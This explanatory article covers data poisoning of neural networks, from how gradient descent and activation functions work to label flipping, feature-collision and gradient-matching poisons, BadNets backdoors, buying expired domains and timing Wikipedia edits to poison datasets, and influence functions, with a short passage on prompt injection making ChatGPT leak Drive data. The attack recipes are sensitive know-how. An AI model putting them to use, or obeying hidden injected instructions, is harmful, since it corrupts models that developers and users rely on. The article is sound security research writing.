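# Data poisoning of neural networks and the role of unbounded activation functions

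## How neural networks learn and what activation functions do

Data poisoning means inserting manipulated examples into a model's training data to change what the model learns. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, distinguishes it from an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and tampers with the inputs it receives in use. Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything, while others want to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels or an unusual phrase.

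In either case the attacker does not need to modify the model directly. Ordinary training on poisoned examples (training examples that the attacker has inserted or altered) changes the model's behaviour through the same arithmetic that lets a network learn to recognise cats from photographs. A reader can follow that arithmetic by hand in a small network.

### From an input to a prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights and biases. A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and scores each class on a fixed list. A toy classifier might have two input numbers, one hidden layer of two units, and three classes (cat, dog and truck). Practical networks differ from it mainly in size and in how the units connect.

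Suppose the input is (1, 2). Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results and adds a bias. The first unit has weights 1 and 0.5 and a bias of zero, so its sum is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The second has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, so its sum is −0.5. Each unit then passes its sum through an activation function, and the result is the unit's activation. The toy network uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the two activations are 2 and 0. The activation function has to be nonlinear because, as Ye (2026) points out in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, a stack of layers would otherwise reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had.

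The output layer takes weighted sums again, one for each class, and applies no activation function to them. If the weights on the first hidden unit are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −0.5 for truck, the sums are 4, 2 and −1 (the second hidden unit is at zero and adds nothing). These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

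Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum is over all classes. The toy network gives cat a probability of 0.876, dog 0.118 and truck 0.006.

Training uses a loss to measure how wrong such a prediction is. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the training label is "cat", the loss is 0.13; if the label is "dog", it is 2.13. Ye derives the two-class version from maximum likelihood, showing that the weights with the smallest total loss are those that make the training labels most probable. This calculation treats the labels as correct regardless of who wrote them.

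### Margin

The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. With logits of 4, 2 and −1:

| Class | Logit | Highest other logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dog | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Truck | −1 | 4 | −5 |

Unless there is a tie, only the winning class has a positive margin, and a larger margin means a more decisive win. Softmax makes the winner $e^{\text{margin}}$ times as probable as the runner-up, here about 7.4 times.

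Margins show differences that are hard to see in probabilities close to 1. If the first hidden unit had an activation of 8 instead of 2, the logits would be 16, 8 and −4, and the probability of "cat" would rise from 0.876 to 0.9997, leaving almost no room for it to rise further. The margin would rise from 2 to 8, and it would keep growing with the activation as long as nothing in the network limited the activation.

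### One step of gradient descent

Training starts from random weights, or from the weights of an earlier model, and improves them in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes their average loss, and works out for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

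$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, $L$ for the loss on the batch, $\nabla_\theta L$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

In the toy network, with the label "cat" and a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the weight from the first hidden unit to "cat" from 2 to about 2.025 and lowers its weight to "dog" from 1 to about 0.976. Those two changes alone raise the margin for this input from 2 to about 2.1. Training still pushes the margin up when the network already classifies an example correctly, because the softmax probability never quite reaches 1, but the push weakens as the margin grows. Training a real model repeats this step many thousands of times.

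### Bounded and unbounded activation functions

An activation function is bounded if its output stays between two fixed limits for every input. It is unbounded if its output can grow without limit as the input grows. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) surveys 400 activation functions, but five are enough to show the difference between bounded and unbounded ones.

| Function | Formula | Range | Slope at large positive inputs |
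|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-x})$ | between 0 and 1 | close to 0 |
| Tanh | $(e^x-e^{-x})/(e^x+e^{-x})$ | between −1 and 1 | close to 0 |
| ReLU | $\max(0,x)$ | 0 and upwards | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | $x$ if $x>0$, otherwise $0.01x$ | all numbers | 1 |
| ReLU6 | $\min(\max(0,x),6)$ | 0 to 6 | 0 |

Given a weighted sum of 1,000, a sigmoid outputs almost exactly 1, ReLU6 outputs 6, and ReLU outputs 1,000. ReLU never outputs less than 0, which is why Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, describe it as "lower-bounded but positively unbounded". Leaky ReLU is unbounded in both directions.

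Language models mostly use smoother functions, but these have no ceiling either. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016). It multiplies the input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For large positive inputs, $\Phi(x)$ is nearly 1, so GELU behaves like ReLU. Shazeer introduced SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). It takes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, which also approaches $x$ for large positive inputs, and multiplies the result by the other sum. When the sum passed through this function is large and positive, doubling both sums roughly quadruples the product, so SwiGLU can grow faster than ReLU.

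Designers have chosen these functions mostly by trial and error. In Shazeer's tests on a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), SwiGLU achieved a log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU in a model of equal size. He offered no explanation and attributed the success of such designs to "divine benevolence". Developers later used SwiGLU in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of language models.

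It isn't clear that language models need an unbounded activation function. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained pairs of models that differed only in the function applied to the first of the two weighted sums. One used the usual function, and the other used a bounded function that rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. The final loss with the bounded function was about 0.1 per cent lower at 9 million parameters and about 0.1 per cent higher at 30 million. When the researchers instead capped the usual function in SwiGLU models that were already trained, the loss rose by 0.03 from about 5.7 in the smaller models and by 0.12 from about 3.6 in the larger ones. Training a network with a bound seems to work better than adding one afterwards, at least at these sizes, which are tiny by current standards. The experiment did not bound the whole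 layer, because the function's output is multiplied by the second weighted sum, which has no upper limit.

### Why ReLU displaced sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh were the usual choices for many years, according to *A Survey on State-of-the-art Deep Learning Applications and Challenges* (2024), but they made networks with many layers hard to train because their slopes can shrink the gradient. To find the effect of a weight in an early layer, a training program works backwards from the loss, multiplying by the weights and the slope of each activation function along the way. The sigmoid's slope peaks at 0.25 at an input of zero and falls to about 0.007 at an input of 5 and about 0.00005 at an input of 10. Ten sigmoid layers therefore contribute a factor of at most 0.25¹⁰, which is less than one in a million. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, but its slope is only about 0.0002 at an input of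 5.

A unit on the flat part of its activation curve is saturated. It passes back almost no gradient, so the layers before it hardly learn, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive input, however large, so it doesn't shrink the gradient there. AlexNet, the image classifier that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, used ReLU. For negative inputs, ReLU has a slope of zero, so a unit whose input is negative for every training example stops learning. Leaky ReLU fixes this by keeping a small positive slope for negative inputs (*Machine Learning*, 2025).

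An activation function that keeps rising but has an upper limit must level off, and its gradient shrinks toward zero where it does. ReLU6 delays this by keeping a slope of 1 between 0 and 6, but its gradient is zero above 6. This creates a trade-off, because the steady gradient that made deep networks easier to train is closely tied to the lack of an upper limit, which critics of ReLU blame for helping poisoners.

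Most deep networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network to a standard mean and spread and then apply a learned scale and shift. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, computes the mean and spread over a batch of examples during training. When the trained network is in use, it applies stored values instead, so it does not limit an unusually large signal from a single input. Layer normalisation, common in language models, computes the mean and spread separately for each input, which limits the overall size of the signal.

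### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers often train a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it general abilities from a very large dataset, and fine-tuning then continues from the resulting weights on a smaller, more specialised one. In Shazeer's experiments, pretraining took 524,288 steps, in which the model filled in missing stretches of web text, and fine-tuning took 131,072 steps on question answering and other language tasks. Large language models usually also undergo preference alignment, which adjusts their answers towards those that people prefer. The formula for a training step has the same form in the first two stages and in many versions of the third. According to Zhao and colleagues, poisoned data can enter at any stage.

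### Measuring an attack

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with a trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, that means outputting the target class, which the attacker chose, instead of the source class, which is the true one. An attacker wants both numbers to be high, because a model with poor clean accuracy would probably never be deployed.

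Wang and colleagues report a typical case on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in a 32 × 32 image. The poisoned networks had an average clean accuracy of 91.6 per cent, against 91.4 per cent for unpoisoned networks, so testing clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. The attack success rate was 99.4 per cent. They also track the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class, because a defence may stop the model from giving the attacker's answer without restoring the right one.

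A classifier can have an attack success rate above zero without having been poisoned. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a mathematical model with two classes and a trigger unrelated to the features that separate them. In this model, a classifier trained without poisoned data still assigns triggered inputs to the target class at its ordinary error rate.

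### The claim about unbounded activations

It is not very controversial that a small share of poisoned examples can change what a model does. Seddik and Seddik start from an experimental finding that poisoning a language model can take a nearly constant number of examples even as the clean training data grow. The claim that activation functions without an upper limit make this easier comes mainly from a group at Pennsylvania State University. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) write that unbounded ReLU activations "allow large signals to propagate" through a network, so that a trigger can overpower the features of the input's true class.

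## Types of poisoning attack and how they reach training data

Wang, Miller and Kesidis's case against ReLU concerns backdoors, but many poisoning attacks have no trigger. Some make a model less accurate overall, and others make it misclassify one particular, unaltered photograph. An upper limit on activations might matter a great deal for one kind of attack and hardly at all for another, so it helps to understand how each kind works before asking how ReLU contributes. It also matters how an outsider could get examples into a training set, because most poisoning researchers assume that they can.

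### Goals, access and knowledge

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on classifiers and other predictive models by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system useless to the people who rely on it (availability breakdown), make it give particular wrong answers (integrity violation), or extract private information from it (privacy compromise). Poisoning attacks mostly target availability and integrity, although NIST also cites experiments in which poisoned data made it easier to infer facts about the rest of the training set.

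NIST distinguishes availability poisoning, which lowers a model's overall performance, from backdoor poisoning and from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output on a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. Some papers call availability poisoning "indiscriminate" or "untargeted" poisoning. The term "targeted" can mislead, since backdoor attacks usually have a target class too.

An attacker who controls part of the training data may or may not control its labels. A backdoor attack also requires someone to put the trigger into an input once the model is in use. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

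Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, they know everything about it, including its training data and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and units). In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing beyond what they can learn by sending it queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to find out how much damage an attack could do at worst.

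### Making the whole model worse

The earliest poisoning attacks aimed to make a system perform worse overall. According to NIST, the first known one was a 2006 attack on a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters by filling spam with words from legitimate email, so that filters trained on it blocked legitimate messages too.

Label flipping is the simplest type of poisoning attack. The attacker gives ordinary training examples the wrong labels, such as labelling a cat as a dog. This has surprisingly little effect on a modern network. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added flipped examples equal to 3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training data and trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 94.95 to 94.79 per cent, presumably because the correctly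 labelled examples outweighed the few mislabelled ones.

A more determined attacker searches for the examples that do the most damage. That is a problem with two levels, because the attacker chooses the data and the developer's training program then chooses the weights:

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_v, \theta_*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_* \in \arg\min_\theta L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \theta)$$

$D_p$ is the set of poisoned examples, $D_{tr}$ the clean training data, and $D_v$ a separate set on which the attacker measures the damage. The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds weights $\theta_*$ with a low loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The left-hand part is the attacker's search for the poison that makes those weights perform worst on $D_v$. Any change to the poison changes the final weights, and retraining the model from scratch for every candidate takes too much computation.

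Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second network to turn ordinary images into poisoned ones. After each update to that network, they ran 20 training steps on the victim model and used second-order derivatives to estimate how its weights would respond to a change in the poison. With the same 3 per cent of poison, ResNet-18 lost 5.54 percentage points of accuracy, about 35 times the loss from label flipping, but still classified 89 per cent of test images correctly. The attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

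Press reports cite much larger effects. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, repeats a claim that poisoning 3 per cent of the training data lowers accuracy by 11 per cent. The numbers match a 2017 result by Steinhardt and colleagues. Lu and colleagues list that attack as one for support vector machines, an older and simpler type of classifier. When Lu and colleagues adapted it to a small convolutional network (the usual design for image classifiers) trained on handwritten digits, accuracy rose by 0.42 points. Attacks that degrade general performance are also hard to hide because, as NIST observes, the damage usually shows up in ordinary performance tests.

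### Causing one chosen error

An attacker who controls the labels can easily make a model misclassify one chosen image by adding that image to the training set with the wrong label, which the model then memorises. Researchers have therefore concentrated on a harder attack, clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example has the label an honest reviewer would give it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with a method known as feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a certain photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog and adjusts its pixels slightly, until it produces nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer as the fish does:

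$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here $t$ is the fish, $b$ is the original dog, and $f(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer for an image $x$. The first term is small when $x$ produces the same activations as the fish. The second is small when $x$ still looks like the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The attacker's program starts from the dog and alternates between a gradient step that brings the activations closer to the fish's and a step that moves the pixels back towards the original dog. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

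A human reviewer sees a dog in the poisoned image and labels it "dog", but its activations lie among those of fish. Training on the image shifts the boundary between the classes to fit that label. The chosen fish has activations very close to those of the poisoned dog, so it ends up on the dog side of the boundary too.

In the easiest setting, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, using 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target image, and it always succeeded. Test accuracy, originally 99.5 per cent, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that the task favoured the attack. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one.

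The attack became much harder when training could change every layer. With one poisoned image, training altered the earlier layers until the image's activations rejoined those of its labelled class, and the boundary between the classes hardly moved. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, each faintly overlaid with the chosen image, to reach success rates of up to 60 per cent.

The formula for feature collision does not reward large activations. The poisoned dog image only has to match the activations of an ordinary fish image, which it could also do in a network with bounded activation functions. If unbounded activations help this attack, their effect must be less direct than the one Wang, Miller and Kesidis describe for triggers.

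Feature collision relies on the earlier layers staying roughly as they were. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, avoided that weakness by matching gradients instead of activations. If the attacker could put the chosen image $x^t$ into the training set with the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$, that example would push the weights in a certain direction at every step. The attacker can't do that in a clean-label attack, but can alter other, correctly labelled images so that their combined push points the same way:

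$$B(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta L(x^t, y^{\text{adv}}), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here, $g_t$ is the gradient that the mislabelled image would produce, and $g_p$ is the combined gradient of the $P$ poisoned images. $\Delta_i$ is the change to the pixels of image $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the image's correct label. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise $B$. If the gradients stay aligned during training, each step that lowers the loss on the poisoned images also makes the wrong answer more likely for the chosen image, which never appears in the training set.

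The attacker adds small random changes to the pixels of images from the target class, then improves those changes over many steps. At each step the attacker's program randomly crops, shifts or flips the images, because the victim's training program will probably do the same and the poison must still work afterwards. This optimisation uses a single pretrained network. MetaPoison, an earlier attack with the same goal, simulated several steps of the victim's training on 24 models at once. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, and that the optimisation in their own attack takes roughly one pass.

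That saving made it practical to attack ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. Altering 0.1 per cent of the training images, by at most 8 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, was enough to compromise a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. In the paper's illustration, slightly altered pictures of labradors cause the trained model to misclassify a photograph of an otter. The attacker knew the model's architecture but not its random starting weights or the order of its training data.

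### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor has to work on inputs that the attacker has never seen, so the attacker teaches the model to respond to a trigger instead of to one picture. NIST credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, with the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker takes some of the training images, stamps the same small patch on each and gives them all the label of the target class. Ordinary training does the rest. For each poisoned image,

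$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\delta, \qquad y' = y_t$$

where $\delta$ is the patch, $m$ is 1 at the pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $y_t$ is the target class. The pictures under the patch may have nothing else in common, so the patch is the easiest thing for the network to associate with the label.

Gu and colleagues first tested a backdoor on handwritten digits, using a small mark in the corner of the image as the trigger. They then trained a classifier of US street signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign carried a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1 per cent. When they retrained the same network to recognise Swedish signs, part of the backdoor survived and lowered accuracy by an average of 25 per cent when the trigger was present.

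In BadNets, Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays another company to train a network, or downloads a pretrained one, and checks only its accuracy on held-out examples. The attacker is the trainer, not an outsider adding images to someone else's dataset, and could change the model in any way. Poisoning the data was a convenient way to fit a trigger detector into an architecture that the customer had already specified. Later researchers used the same construction to study attackers with much less access, and they made the triggers less obvious. NIST lists triggers that blend into the whole image and, for face recognition, physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings.

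### Mislabelled and clean-label poison

Goal and labelling are separate choices, and attackers have combined them in several ways.

| Attack | Goal | Change to the example | Label | Does the attacker alter inputs in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | General degradation | None | Wrong | No |
| Lu and colleagues' optimised attack | General degradation | A second network rewrites the image | Original label | No |
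| Poison Frogs | One chosen error | Small change that matches activations | Correct | No |
| Witches' Brew | One chosen error | Small change that matches gradients | Correct | No |
| BadNets | Backdoor | Visible patch | Wrong | Yes |

Someone who compares pictures with their labels can catch mislabelled poison, since a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign looks wrong with or without a sticker on it. The same check misses clean-label poison because its labels are correct. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out, though, because a wrong label pushes the weights directly towards the error, while a correct one has to do so indirectly. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use wrong labels.

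Often the attacker cannot control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware classifiers, for which anyone can submit a file but antivirus programs or other outside methods label it. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish between attacks that change only the label, attacks that change only the input, and attacks that change both or fabricate whole examples. The distinction is less useful for language models in pretraining, because they learn by predicting parts of the text from other parts, so whoever writes a web page supplies both the input and the "label".

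### Attacks that resemble poisoning

People confuse poisoning with several attacks that do not tamper with training data. One is the evasion attack, which feeds adversarial inputs to a finished model. A stop sign with an adversarial sticker can look much like one with a backdoor trigger. Gu and colleagues explain that the adversarial sticker has to exploit a weakness already present in an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor attacker can pick almost any sticker and train the model to respond to it.

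An attacker with access to a finished model can also edit its weights by hand. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found units that responded differently when a trigger was present, strengthened that response and connected it to the target class's logit. Their backdoors had attack success rates of at least 96 per cent on four image datasets. The method involved no training on poisoned examples, so inspecting the training data would not reveal the backdoors. NIST classes direct changes to a model's parameters as model poisoning, separate from data poisoning.

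Prompt injection is an attack on language models in use. The attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or image, and the model follows them when it reads that material. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which hidden instructions led ChatGPT to leak personal data from a Google Drive account. The attack does not change the model's weights, so a new conversation without that material proceeds normally.

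Poisoned retrieval is easy to mistake for data poisoning because of its name. Many chatbots look up web pages or company documents before they answer, and an attacker can change the answers by planting a false document among them. Deleting the document ends the effect because the model was not trained on it. If a developer later trains a model on the document, it becomes a poisoned example, and deleting it afterwards does not remove its effect on that model.

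### Borderline cases

Large datasets contain many honest labelling errors, and training treats them the same way as malicious ones. The definition of poisoning excludes honest errors only because nobody made them to change the model. Honest errors also tend to do less harm. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that large networks tolerate a lot of random label noise but can fail after a minuscule amount of deliberately designed noise. However, intent can't be reliably inferred from the data. NIST cites a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in a dataset.

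Artists use the tool Nightshade to alter their pictures subtly before posting them online. The changes are almost invisible to people but make the pictures harder for AI systems to learn from, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. This fits the definition of poisoning, because the artist manipulates an example to change what a model learns from it. The definition applies regardless of who is in the right, though "attacker" is an awkward word for an artist who owns the pictures, which a developer may have taken without asking.

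Lu and colleagues describe related research on "unlearnable examples", in which a dataset's owner alters it so that nobody can train a useful model on it. They also cite the criticism that such alterations give owners a false sense of security. TechRadar gives no measurement of Nightshade's effect on any commercial model.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that describes the network's output as a coordinated attempt to get AI models to reproduce Russian propaganda. If that was the purpose and developers trained on the pages, the pages were poisoned examples. Propaganda written only for human readers would not count as poisoning, even if a model learned the same falsehoods from it.

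Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that popular chatbots cited domains associated with the network, but these citations do not establish that the propaganda changed the models' weights. The chatbots may well have retrieved the pages through web search while answering. To show poisoning, the researchers would need something like a model that repeats the network's claims with web search switched off but did not repeat them before training on the pages.

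### Buying expired domains and timing Wikipedia edits

Researchers studying poisoning long assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. Carlini and colleagues tested this assumption. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired, and anyone can buy an expired name and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who later downloads from it see different images.

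At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of about 400 million, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day it was released, expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total hosted 0.1 per cent of its images.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They answered every image request with a "not found" error and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

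They then tested the attack's effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. They could replace images but not captions, so they chose images whose captions already mentioned the class they wanted. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a particular picture in 60 per cent of attempts. A second test, which tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

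Wikipedia required a different approach, because volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers usually train on official snapshots, and the program that makes them copies articles in a predictable order. An edit made shortly before the program reaches an article can enter the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site.

Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the program would reach an article. Using past records of how quickly volunteers undid bad edits, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. The researchers calculated these figures without editing any articles, and they concede that IP bans and limits on the rate of editing would probably keep a real attacker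 well below them.

The repairs were partial. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes in any way. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. The option protects people who use it from split-view poisoning, but it also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

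Carlini and colleagues proposed saving Wikipedia articles to each snapshot in random order, or delaying its release by a day so that volunteers could clean it first. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper mentions no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would help with text from the open web, which has no trusted original for comparison and no editors to undo the damage.

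The researchers also checked two datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way, searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match was a domain that a speculator had bought to show advertisements.

### Contributed data

Some systems learn from data that outsiders supply. Spam filters are trained on the messages that people receive, and developers may fine-tune chatbots on users' conversations and ratings. Shafahi and colleagues describe a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't alter the competitor's messages, but it can send its own to people at the organisation that uses the filter and wait for those emails to enter the training data. Fine-tuning datasets are small, so a given number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of them. The setting in which the attack needed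 only one altered picture, with most layers frozen and a small dataset, resembles fine-tuning that takes little compute.

The real incidents that NIST lists all involved systems that kept learning after release. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter and updated it from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let their messages through. Attackers also submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to get that whole family of ransomware misclassified.

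Tay is the clearest case of outsiders changing a deployed system through the data it learned from. Even for Tay, NIST describes the system's behaviour and fate but doesn't compare its weights before and after. For Gmail, NIST describes only attempts. All three systems were updated continuously, so attackers' submissions could quickly change the product. A web page, by contrast, has to get through collection and filtering before a developer trains on it, perhaps months later.

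### Campaigns to poison scraped text

Activists have recently taken up this slower route. TechRadar describes an online movement that wants to make future versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and other models less reliable. Some of its supporters propose flooding the internet with misleading AI-generated text, and others discuss uploading corrupted information and waiting for developers to collect it. Their motives include anger at companies that train on creative work.

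These attempts are so far mostly stated intentions. TechRadar reports no test of whether any of the material entered a training set, and warns that AI companies filter their data. The image experiments by Lu and colleagues also give some reason, by analogy, to doubt the plan. Crude errors barely affected accuracy at 3 per cent of the training data, a share that volunteers would struggle to reach on the open web. Volunteers who agreed on one narrow falsehood or one trigger phrase would come closer to the attacks that work with very little poison. Neither TechRadar's account of the activists nor ExecutiveGov's account of the Pravda network identifies a deployed language model whose weights changed as a result.

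## How a single example changes a network's weights

Flipping the labels on 3 per cent of CIFAR-10 barely changed a network's accuracy, yet Shafahi and colleagues changed a prediction with one altered photograph. An example's effect depends on how far it moves the weights and which other inputs that movement affects. Both can be calculated exactly for simple models, and some of the results carry over to neural networks.

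### The attacker's problem and the victim's

A backdoor attack poses the same two-level problem as Lu and colleagues' attack, but with a different goal. The attacker wants a low loss on a set $T$ of inputs that carry the trigger and have the target class as their label:

$$\min_{D_p} \; L(T,\theta_*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_* \in \arg\min_\theta \; L(D_{tr},\theta) + \beta\, L(D_p,\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta\|^2$$

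(A full statement would also require good accuracy on clean data.) The victim's half follows *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), which includes two adjustable numbers, $\beta$ and $\lambda$. $\beta$ sets how much the poisoned examples count in training, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as any other example). The last term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

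The attacker controls $D_p$ but not $\theta_*$, so planning an attack requires predicting how a change in the data will affect training. Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining.

### Influence functions

At the minimum of the loss, the pushes from all the training examples and from the penalty cancel out, so the gradient is zero. If one example $z$ then counts slightly more, the balance breaks, and the weights move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss. In a steep-sided bowl a small movement restores the balance, while in a shallow one it takes a large movement. The Hessian, $H$, is the table of second derivatives that describes this curvature. If $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on $z$,

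$$\frac{d\theta_*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_*)$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the influence of $z$ on that input:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_*)$$

A negative value means giving $z$ more weight lowers the loss on the test input. Dividing the value by $n$ gives an estimate of the effect of adding $z$ once to $n$ examples.

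The simplest case is an average, which is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the data. Its influence function is $z$ minus the current average, where $z$ is the added value. If 100 measurements average 10 and someone adds a measurement of 111, the estimated rise is 101/100 = 1.01, and the true rise is 101/101 = 1.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces influence functions to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics. Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-Box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). A network with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so they used approximations that avoid computing the full matrix. They also used the influence estimates to construct poisoned images that people could not tell from the originals.

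*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. For models with such a loss, the estimate is usually close to the result of retraining. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and in some directions it is flat or curves downwards. The inverse $H^{-1}$ may therefore not exist, and researchers have to alter the Hessian to get an answer. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the training examples' pushes on the weights have not cancelled out.

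*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence-function estimates were fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. The cause is not settled. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined those experiments because they found the proposed explanation unclear.

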